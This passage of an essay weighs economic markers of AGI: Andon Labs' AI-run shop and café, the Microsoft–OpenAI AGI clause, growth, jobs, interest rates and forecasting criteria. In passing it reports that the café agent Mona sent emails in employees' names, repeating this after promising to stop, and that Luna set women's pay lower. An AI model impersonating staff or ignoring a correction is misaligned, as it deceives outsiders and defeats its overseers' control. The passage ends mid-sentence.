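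The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported revenue of about $4,660 in two weeks. A customer had paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up had paid $317 to put its name on a pastry. If the total includes those two deals, they made up more than a quarter of it, and a café run by a human might not have attracted either.

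Sales then seem to have slowed. By about 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, according to AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026). Much of the money went on one-off setup costs, and some went on 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders.

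The café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Ten customers spending $8 each would bring in $80, which would not cover one barista's pay for a day.

Some of Mona's difficulties were legal. Swedes identify themselves to companies and government offices with BankID, a digital identity that software can't get. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices because the supplier didn't ask for BankID. Humans had to help with business registration and tax filings. When Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it sent emails in the name of an Andon Labs employee. After a warning, it promised to stop,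 but then did it again in another employee's name.

### Who signed the lease

In both businesses, the agent makes most of the daily decisions, but Andon Labs owns the money, signed the lease and bears the loss. The agent's legal position is like that of the coat shop's manager when she worked for the chain. Luna applied for credit, but on behalf of a shop that Andon Labs owns through a subsidiary. Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco workers and guarantees their pay. SUCCESS reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour lower than a man's. If that broke the law, the company would be liable.

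Andon Labs can overrule Luna at any time. A monitoring system compares Luna's actions with its instructions and alerts the staff, who can step in through the company's chat software. Petersson told Business Insider that they would do so if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Luna writes in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it makes dozens of decisions a day and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. This is normal for a manager, but it means the record doesn't show what Luna would do alone.

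In InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), Emrah Kahkaya of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology asks who would be to blame if a customer at the café got food poisoning. The company that runs the café would probably be liable for compensation. His better point is that somebody has to notice the mistakes. Mona depends on the barista to say when the eggs are off.

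### Why the simulated profits did not carry over

Vending-Bench fixes in advance many of the factors that decide whether a shop survives. Its vending machine is already in a place where people buy drinks, and the site costs $2 a day. Luna had to sell enough to cover $250 a day in rent and work out what an affluent neighbourhood was missing, since managing stock well doesn't help much if few people want it.

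The simulated agent also gets accurate information about its business. It can look up what is in the storeroom, while Mona had to learn from the staff that the kitchen had no stove. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames much of the over-ordering on Mona's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. She says Mona forgets an old order once it drops out of the window. The context window can't be the whole explanation, because models in the first Vending-Bench study broke down whatever the size of their windows. Luna had also written down its rules, the usual remedy for forgetting, and then lost track of the document.

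AI fees also affect whether a business makes a profit. Astra's fees in the simulation were about 5 percent of its final balance, while Luna's were about equal to the shop's revenue. A small shop needs nearly as many decisions as a busy one, so it can't easily afford an AI manager billed by the message. These fees should become less of a problem as AI gets cheaper, but Andon Market would have lost money even without them.

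Neither shop is a fair test of whether an AI could make money in retail. Johnson told Axios that the staff were "not pushing sales". Andon Labs also didn't run a comparable shop with a human manager, who might have lost money selling candles at that rent too.

AI systems have been more successful at mathematics than at business. In the autumn of 2026, they proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Fable 5.2, which came twelfth at running a vending machine, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

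With that kind of checking, a system can fail most of the time and still succeed. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts is right is about 99 percent, and a checker will find it. The failed attempts use up only computing time. But if Luna makes 30 decisions a day and gets 99 percent of them right, it makes about 45 mistakes in five months, and all of them affect the shop. No program can check whether a neighbourhood wants candles, and it may take months to find out.

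### Claims that AI-run businesses make money

An AI-run business with ordinary customers and complete accounts would provide better evidence, but the public record contains little of this kind. Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) called Luna's shop "reportedly profitable" in April, the month other outlets reported the $13,000 loss. Manfred's company had no reported revenue when ClawBank announced it, and most sellers who take x402 payments earn almost nothing.

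In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi mentions that Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. The experiment is reasonable, but a profit would be hard to interpret because Mollick has a large audience, and some of them might buy out of curiosity.

Trading programs and vending machines make money with hardly any human input. But a person decided what to sell and how, so the profit mostly reflects that person's idea. A convincing case of an AI running a business would need the AI to make those choices too.

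Showing that an AI can run a business at a profit would also require honest bookkeeping. Suppose a man says his agent earned $3,000 last month from an online shop. If he spent $1,200 on advertising, $900 on goods and $400 on the AI, the profit is $500. If he also spent 20 hours fixing the agent's mistakes, that profit amounts to part-time pay of $25 an hour for his own work. Readers would also need to know how many shops his agents had opened before this one. Until somebody publishes figures of this kind, the office vending machines are probably the best candidates for a profitable business run by an AI, though they are small.

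### Publicity or research?

Barmann calls Andon Market a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up behind it, though he adds that it might be a preview of how ordinary businesses will work. Andon Labs does have something to sell, since it announced in September that it was opening up its platform. Stories about an AI that fires people are good advertising, and so are stories about an AI's mistakes, such as buying 120 eggs it can't cook.

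The founders say that AIs will soon employ people, and that it's better to discover the problems now, in an experiment where the workers' pay is guaranteed. Their conduct partly supports this rationale. They published embarrassing details that a marketing department would have cut, and they replayed the dismissal with seven models to see how each would handle it. In his talk, Petersson describes turning the real shops' histories into repeatable evaluations in this way. Such evaluations are useful research that a single shop couldn't otherwise provide.

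Both accounts can be true. The publicity matters for judging the AI mainly because it probably raised sales, since some customers went out of their way to visit Andon Market after hearing about the experiment. A profit would therefore have been weak evidence of the AI's ability, while the loss is somewhat stronger evidence that the business was bad.

The founders' purpose doesn't answer the objection in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, that the experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part. Mona applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it reversed a decision. Andon Labs doesn't pay for the police officer's time. Willison wants a human to approve any message that affects outsiders. This would be considerate, but it would make the shops less informative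 about what an AI can do unaided.

### How close is anyone to Suleyman's million?

Andon Market started with $100,000, the same amount that an agent in Suleyman's test has to turn into $1 million. After five months, Luna had $61,186 left and probably hadn't paid the rent. The original test specified a web shop, so Luna wouldn't have needed a lease or had to deal with late employees, but its stock and prices would have been a problem online too.

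The simulated results look much closer to passing Suleyman's test. Astra turned $500 into $15,515, a 31-fold increase, while the test requires a tenfold one. But growth is easier from $500, because one machine can sell enough drinks to produce it. An agent with $100,000 would need to find dozens of good sites or a better business, and finding them would be the hard part. No agent is publicly known to have passed the original test, though Truth Terminal met a much looser version.

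Luna's loss is only weak evidence about whether AGI has arrived, because many capable people would have lost money on that shop. Suppose the probability that the shop would still be losing money after five months is 0.8 with a manager as able as a competent human, and 0.95 with a less able one. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.84, and the loss lowers a 20 percent estimate that AGI has arrived to about 17 percent.

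The mistakes are more informative than the loss. A competent human manager rarely forgets to schedule any staff for three days or loses the handbook she wrote. If errors like these had a probability of 0.1 with AGI and 0.5 without it, the same estimate would fall to about 5 percent. Legal barriers also explain less here than they did for loans and bank accounts, since Andon Labs signed whatever needed a signature. But Luna made the scheduling mistake in April, using the models available then, so a fair test of this autumn's models would require a new shop.

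## Would profits, jobs or growth mark the arrival better?

Profits, jobs and growth would probably not be better markers on their own. They are totals over millions of transactions, so they are much harder to stage than a first loan to an AI. But they tend to change years after the technology that drives them, and they also change for many other reasons. In late 2026, AI's clearest effect on American growth comes from building data centres, which reflects what investors expect of AI more than what it can do.

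### The $100 billion clause

Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once depended on whether AGI had arrived. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license the company only "pre-AGI" technology. Their contract, which became public this year at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access by deciding that AGI had arrived. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy.

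The 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly added a profit threshold to their definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a news report on documents that OpenAI had given its investors. According to the report, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* treats this as an addition to the requirement that AGI outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

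The $100 billion was the point at which OpenAI's early investors could be paid in full, not an estimate of what general intelligence is worth. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and any profit above the cap was due to its non-profit parent, as Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* explains. Microsoft expected most of that money, with a target of $92 billion in its planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

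The threshold made commercial sense, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. But the words "ability to generate" were open to dispute. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it had announced that its newest model could eventually earn $100 billion, no auditor could have checked the claim.

Under an agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not give the definition that the panel would apply. Verification would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which reportedly brought Microsoft $866 million in the first nine months of that year. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were due to expire in 2030 anyway. Microsoft kept its rights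 to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI's accompanying restructuring abolished the cap on profits, which had been the source of the $100 billion figure.

The panel arrangement lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in force. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies had tried a definition in words, a sum of money and a panel of experts before settling on calendar dates.

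### Profit without AGI, and AGI without profit

Profit depends on what a company can charge as well as on what its product can do. Suppose an AI does an hour of office work for $2 of computing, when a person would cost $50. If only one company has it, that company might charge $40 and earn $38 an hour. It would reach $100 billion in profit after selling 2.6 billion hours, which is a year's work for 1.3 million people. If five companies have equally good AIs, competition might push the price down to $2.50. A company earning 50 cents an hour would have to sell 200 billion hours, a year's work for 100 million people, to make the same profit from an equally capable AI.

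Competition between AI companies looks strong. The Harvard economist Jason Furman told Krugman (2026), in *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman*, that AI doesn't seem to work like internet search, where Google ended up with 90 percent of the market. People can switch between Claude and ChatGPT, and Claude will help a customer who complains about her bill move to ChatGPT. So AGI might make its developers little money. Much of the benefit could go to the hospitals and coat shops that use it, or to their customers through lower prices, which wouldn't appear as profit anywhere.

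AGI could also be too expensive to sell widely. A system that matched any professional and used $200 of computing an hour would satisfy most cognitive definitions of AGI, but few employers would pay for it when a person costs $50 an hour.

A company could also pass $100 billion without AGI. It could sell fifty narrow products that each earn $2 billion, or hold an ordinary monopoly that earns $5 billion a year for 20 years, since the reported clause had no deadline.

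Revenue is an even worse guide than profit, since companies can sell a great deal at a loss. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* reports the economist Jared Bernstein's estimate that the AI industry's revenue is just under $300 billion. He thinks the industry would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its investment.

### A world growing at 10 percent

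In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a test based on a much larger total, the output of the world economy. In *Satya Nadella*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called companies' own declarations of AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent. He argued that if AI is like the industrial revolution, it should produce that kind of growth. He also mentioned 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for developed countries, so his test is less strict than the 10 percent figure suggests. He had a stake in the question, because at the time Microsoft stood to lose its rights if OpenAI declared AGI early.

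World output usually grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it every 23 years. At 10 percent it would double every seven years. People who write about "transformative AI" often have even faster growth in mind. For example, Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth considered 30 percent a year, which would double output every 2.6 years.

An economy could have AGI and still fail Nadella's test. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary futures. In Tool World, AI only helps people to work and invent. In Agent World, AI agents can replace any worker or researcher, and companies can create more agents by buying more computing. Output in Agent World is

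Y = K^α × [A × (H + ωN)]^(1 − α)

Here K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. One agent does the work of ω humans. The exponent α is capital's share of output, about a third. Tool World has the same equation without ωN.

If agents doubled the effective workforce overnight, output would rise by only 59 percent (2^(2/3) = 1.59), because the economy would have no more machines or buildings than before. To raise output by 10 percent in a year through extra workers alone, the effective workforce would have to grow by 15 percent. For an economy with 160 million workers, that means adding the equivalent of 25 million people in the first year and more in every later year. The economy would have to produce the chips and electricity to run these agents, however capable each one was.

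Sytsma simulated both worlds from 2025 to 2045 many times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random. An agent was worth between one and ten humans, society spent between 0.3 and 10 percent of output on computing, and computing became 15 percent cheaper every year until its price reached a floor. Agent World grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and 2.6 points faster in the median run. By 2045 its economy was on average about 3.6 times as large. If Tool World grew 2 percent a year and Agent World steadily grew 3.8 points faster, Agent World's economy would be only about twice as large by then, so a few runs with explosive growth probably pull the average up.

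Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes, not predictions. Agent World assumes that AI is safe, replaces people perfectly and meets no resistance. Tool World grows more slowly largely because the model assumes that human population limits its growth. Even so, Tool World came out ahead in about 2 percent of runs, in which the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

Although nearly all of these assumptions favour growth, Agent World grows by an average of only 4 to 6 percent a year. It has human-level AI by assumption, but its growth would typically stay below the 10 percent mark for two decades. It might meet Nadella's 5 percent mark for developed countries. Growth accelerates dramatically only after 2040, and only in economies where AI makes up more than 90 percent of the research workforce.

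Growth of 10 percent would still be very strong evidence if it happened. Suppose its probability in a given year is 0.05 if AGI has arrived and 0.001 if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 50, so seeing such growth would raise a 20 percent estimate that AGI has arrived to 93 percent. A year without such growth would lower the estimate only to 19 percent.

### Why productivity lags behind technology

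Electricity is the standard example of a technology that spread slowly at first. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Factories took about 40 years from the start of the electric age to get half their mechanical power from electric motors.

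Factory owners had steam engines that still worked, and scrapping them didn't pay. A steam engine drove its machines through long shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand wherever the shafts ran. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor and owners could arrange the building around the work. In the 1920s productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing.

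Computers followed a similar path. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, made the comparison when economists were puzzled that a wave of inventions in microelectronics had raised productivity so slowly. The gains came later in the 1990s, and even then people could miss them. In 1998 Krugman predicted that by 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, points out that America was already well into a productivity boom driven by information technology when Krugman wrote this.

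The statistics may even get worse at first. If the coat shop's owner spends 100 hours putting her stock records into a form that an agent can use, she has worked more and sold no more coats. Her work is an investment, but official statistics mostly treat such spending as a running cost. Measured productivity therefore dips and recovers later, a pattern that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) reports their estimate that American productivity was 15.9 percent higher by 2017 than the official figures showed.

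Nadella thinks changing the way people work will again be the real challenge with AI. He recalled that before email and spreadsheets, a multinational company made its forecasts by faxing numbers around and typing them into memos. Spreadsheets helped once companies changed how they made forecasts.

Unlike a dynamo, AGI could do some of the reorganising itself, such as tidying the shop's records overnight. AI would therefore probably take less than the 40 years that electricity took, though leases, laws and customers' habits would still take time to change.

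### Growth from building data centres

AI can also raise a country's growth before it does much work, because building data centres adds to output. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats AI investment and data centres' electricity use as preconditions for economic change, not as proof of growth.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the American economy would look like without the boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Spending above the earlier trend was 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. But roughly one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, and GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company pays $100 million for a data centre that contains $75 million of imported chips, American GDP rises by $25 million.

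Furman estimates that the building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rose. The estimate leaves out any gains from using AI. Furman thinks he can see some, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think this mostly began before generative AI.

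A much bigger number circulated a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's observation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure compares the rise in one category of spending with the rise in the total. It doesn't subtract imported equipment or allow for what would have happened otherwise. Furman said at the time that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up for about half of the lost growth. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that the boost from AI hardware largely disappeared in the last three months of 2025 after accounting for imports.

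Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP however capable its AI turns out to be. The growth can also be temporary. In Furman's model, an end to the boom and to the gains in AI shares would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point in the year after.

### Jobs

Employment seems closer to what people mean by AGI, since Nilsson's and Mann's tests both count jobs. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, describe the effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed. They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later.

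The AI boom also partly hides any job losses caused by AI. Furman estimates that data centre construction and rising share prices have together lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, or about half a million people in a workforce of 170 million. AI could have put half a million others out of work over the same period without changing the unemployment rate.

Counting the layoffs that companies blame on AI doesn't solve the problem, because each company chooses the reason it gives. A firm that hired too many people during a boom may prefer to credit AI than admit that sales are weak. The count also misses junior workers whom companies never hired, which matters if AI affects people starting out first. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, so even a large number of AI layoffs is hard to see in the total.

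Furman worries most that a recession will make the losses permanent. Companies that had laid people off because of AI might then not rehire them, a possibility that "terrifies" him, IBTimes UK reports. If he is right, the jobs figures could change suddenly, perhaps years after AI became able to do the work, and many people would blame the recession.

### Interest rates as an early signal

Interest rates could in principle avoid the lag, because they depend on what people expect. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would already be high.

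The argument is that people who expect AI to make them much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and may even want to borrow against their future income. People who expect AI to kill everyone in ten years also have little reason to save. If enough people held either belief, fewer would want to lend and more would want to borrow, so real interest rates would rise long before the AI existed. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far too low to reflect such beliefs, so investors as a whole apparently didn't expect either outcome soon.

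Economists often summarise the first part in a formula:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their own spending, and γ is how strongly that growth discourages saving. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives a rate of 11 percent. A 1 percent chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to the rate.

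Investors who expect transformative AI to raise real interest rates can bet on it by selling long-term bonds short. At a real rate of 2 percent, a promise of $1,000 in 30 years is worth $552 today. If the rate rises to 4 percent, the promise is worth $308. An investor who sold such bonds short before the rise would make a great deal of money, so low rates suggest that few investors with much money believe in transformative AI strongly enough to act on it.

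Expecting AI may lead people to save more, which would lower interest rates. A worker who fears losing her job to AI has good reason to save, and if most of the gains go to a few owners, she won't expect to be richer. Money might also become more useful after AGI, for example if it could buy extra decades of healthy life. Bond investors may know a lot about inflation and very little about AI. These possibilities make low rates weaker evidence that AGI is far away, though I would not expect them to cancel the effect of a widespread belief in 10 percent growth.

 

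High interest rates would be ambiguous too, because the data-centre boom itself pushes them up. The American economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above its target, so the Fed responds to extra spending on data centres by raising rates. People in Furman's simulation form their expectations from past data, so the whole rise in rates comes from present spending and none from the belief that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe. Timing might help to separate the two causes. A building boom should mostly raise rates for the next few years, while a belief that AGI will arrive in the 2040s should also raise them on bonds that mature after that.

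### Totals against single events

| Signal | When it appears | How easily someone could stage it | How clearly AI is the cause | Whether it can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First loan to an AI | Early, if the law allows it | Easily | Clear that an AI took part, less clear that its ability mattered | The loan stays on record, but the AI can default |
| $100 billion in profits | Late, or never if competition is strong | Partly, through accounting | Unclear | Yes, through later losses |
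| Job losses | Late, perhaps suddenly in a recession | Easily for layoff announcements, hardly at all for total employment | Unclear | Yes, if companies rehire |
| 10 percent growth | Very late | Hardly at all | Fairly clear at 10 percent, unclear at 3 | Yes, and statisticians revise the figures |
| Higher real interest rates | Possibly before AGI | Hardly at all | Unclear | Yes, within days |

An economic total is hard to fake only if it is large compared with the resources of the people who want to move it. A company can't fake 10 percent growth in the world economy, but it can make revenue look stronger through circular deals, in which a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. Bernstein worries about this kind of financing, though mainly because it could make a crash worse.

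A first loan happens on a particular day, and it remains the first even if the borrower defaults a month later. Growth, however, has to last before it means much, because a year of 7 percent might just be recovery from a deep recession. A growth milestone therefore needs a rule for how many years the growth must last, and each extra year delays the answer.

Totals for smaller groups of companies may avoid some of these weaknesses. If 500 companies run by AI agents took out unsecured loans, the share that had repaid after three years would be known long before any change in GDP appeared. A single lender seeking publicity could not stage the result, and comparing those companies with similar ones run by human managers would show how much of it came from the AI.

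## How can such a milestone be turned into a forecast that can be settled?

Someone must write down in advance which events would count, by what date they must happen, and who decides if people disagree. Forecasters call these rules resolution criteria. A publicity stunt can settle the question if the criteria are loose, but strict criteria can delay the answer for years or leave it to a judge who can't see the evidence.

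Nobody can score a forecast without criteria. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". The report scores its own predictions every year, and it counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. A prediction with several conditions is right only if all of them are met. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that "AGI 2027" comes with no definition, so there are no conditions to check. By the standard of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, AGI had arrived before the report came out.

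### The Metaculus questions on AGI

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. Its easier AGI question concerns the first "weakly general" AI, though an earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the full name. The criteria in that version require a single system that can

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize,
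- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to,
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

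The harder question, on the first "general" AI, requires a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine. The system must also use a suitable robot body to assemble a complicated model car, do well in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems. Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, has a copy of this question. That copy can settle if someone demonstrates such a system, if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that they have one, or if the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

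In mid-2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was September 2027, with the middle half of forecasts between September 2026 and November 2029. For general AI, the median was November 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. These dates have moved a lot. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the forecast for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020 and later October 2042, then became January 2026 within about a year.

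The question was still unsettled after January 2026. In February, Ethan Mollick argued that AI had met three of the four conditions, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the pronoun test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, leaving only the Atari game. But the criteria require a single system to meet every condition. A newer model could probably pass all three tests, but someone would have to demonstrate it. It is also nearly impossible to check the limit of ten SAT exams in the training data for a model trained on much of the web.

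The Turing test is the most disputed condition. GPT-4.5 passed a test with five-minute conversations, in which the judges were students and paid online participants. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the Loebner finals as much harder. Four judges each questioned a bot and a human for 25 minutes, and the bot had to fool half of them. Judges could keep pressing on any weak point they found. A bot could also give itself away by knowing too much, for example the exact population of Norway.

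The Loebner Prize no longer exists, and Metaculus settled its separate question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* as "ambiguous". One trader on Manifold sold his shares in a similar question because somebody would have to bother to run the test, and because AI companies train their models not to pass as human. A very capable AI might therefore exist for years without settling the question. The same problem arises with an AI that can't open a bank account because the law forbids it.

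### Letting a panel decide

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, uses a panel as the judge. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting. In the spring of 2026, it asked them about an AI that anyone can buy and that

- outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and
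- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

Systems are compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people start working with AI. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panel agrees that a system meets this standard.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming it does happen, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, and their median year was 2047.

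The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives a chance of about 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the figures are medians of separate answers.)

The panel's dates are much later than those on Metaculus partly because the panel's criteria are much harder to satisfy. An AI that beat the best professionals in every desk job except psychotherapy would not meet them. The panel may also be too cautious. Its experts expected the best AI to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, but METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all of the panel's earlier forecasts were also far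 more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

A panel can handle cases that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria, but people are then forecasting what the panel will say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because of confusion between forecasting an event and forecasting panellists' answers about it. LEAP is a three-year project, so somebody would have to assemble a new panel to vote in 2050.

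Even forecasters can be unsure whether their own predictions came true. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided she was clearly wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

### Existing questions about AI-run businesses

Several forecasting questions concern economic milestones, though few people have answered some of them. One such milestone is Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million. In a 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024), 58 forecasters gave it a 17.8 percent chance of happening before 2030. Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* specifies net income, which avoids confusing sales with profit. It settles on a credible report, such as a company's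 blog post, so a false claim might be enough to settle it.

Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* has more careful criteria. The AI starts with an internet connection and no more than $100. Trading and gambling don't count, and neither does any activity where someone can easily run many agents and let a few get lucky. This last rule is meant to prevent a lucky success from counting when the failures go unreported, but it's hard to apply because opening a hundred web shops is about as easy as placing a hundred bets. In December 2025, traders put the chance of a "yes" at 11 percent.

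*When will the first company with a market cap* (will_aldred, 2024) is a Metaculus question about when a company of a given value will first be openly run by an AI chief executive. In a 2025 copy of the question, the median date was August 2050 for a company worth $1 billion and June 2065 for one worth $1 trillion, but only 18 people had answered. An older Metaculus question, *By 2021 will there be a court case*, was about a court case testing whether a program can be the sole partner in an American LLC, and it resolved as No.

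Another question on Manifold is whether a leading AI company will state that an agent has managed a large training run without human approval. The company's statement settles the question, so the answer is easy to find, but the company can choose the date. None of these questions is about a loan.

### Drafting a question about credit

A first draft might be: "Will an AI obtain a credit line without a human co-signer by the end of 2028?"

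A publicised loan like the one from Bank of Bots might already settle this as Yes, and a flash loan fits the wording. So would a loan involving a shell company, meaning one with little business of its own. For example, a man who owns two companies could put an AI agent in charge of one and have the other lend it $50,000. No human would have co-signed the loan, but he would only have moved his own money between his companies.

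Each condition that blocks one of these cases has a cost.

| Added condition | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The lender has no financial ties to the borrower, its owner or the AI's developer | Loans between one person's companies | Somebody has to trace who owns private firms |
| The loan is unsecured and lasts at least 12 months | Flash loans and loans against a deposit | A borrower with plenty of cash is nearly as safe as one with collateral, so the rules need a limit on cash |
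| No human or parent company is liable | Co-signing under another name | The judge has to see a private contract |
| The loan is at least $50,000 | Loans that a lender can write off as advertising | A genuine loan of $49,000 doesn't count |
| The borrower pays on time for a year | Loans that nobody expected back | The answer arrives at least a year later |
| Three unrelated lenders do it | A single lender that wants a headline | The answer may take years longer |

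The liability condition needs the most care. Lenders usually keep the right to sue an owner who lied on the application, so a question that counts only loans without this right might never settle as Yes. The condition therefore has to allow claims for fraud and exclude every other claim against a human. It still can't exclude an unwritten promise, since a well-known start-up might repay its agent's loan to avoid embarrassment even if the contract doesn't require it to.

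The judge also has to establish that the AI runs the company. If the owner overrules it twice a month, some people will say she is in charge. A rule barring her from approving individual purchases is clearer, though she could still steer the AI by rewriting its instructions.

A final version might be:

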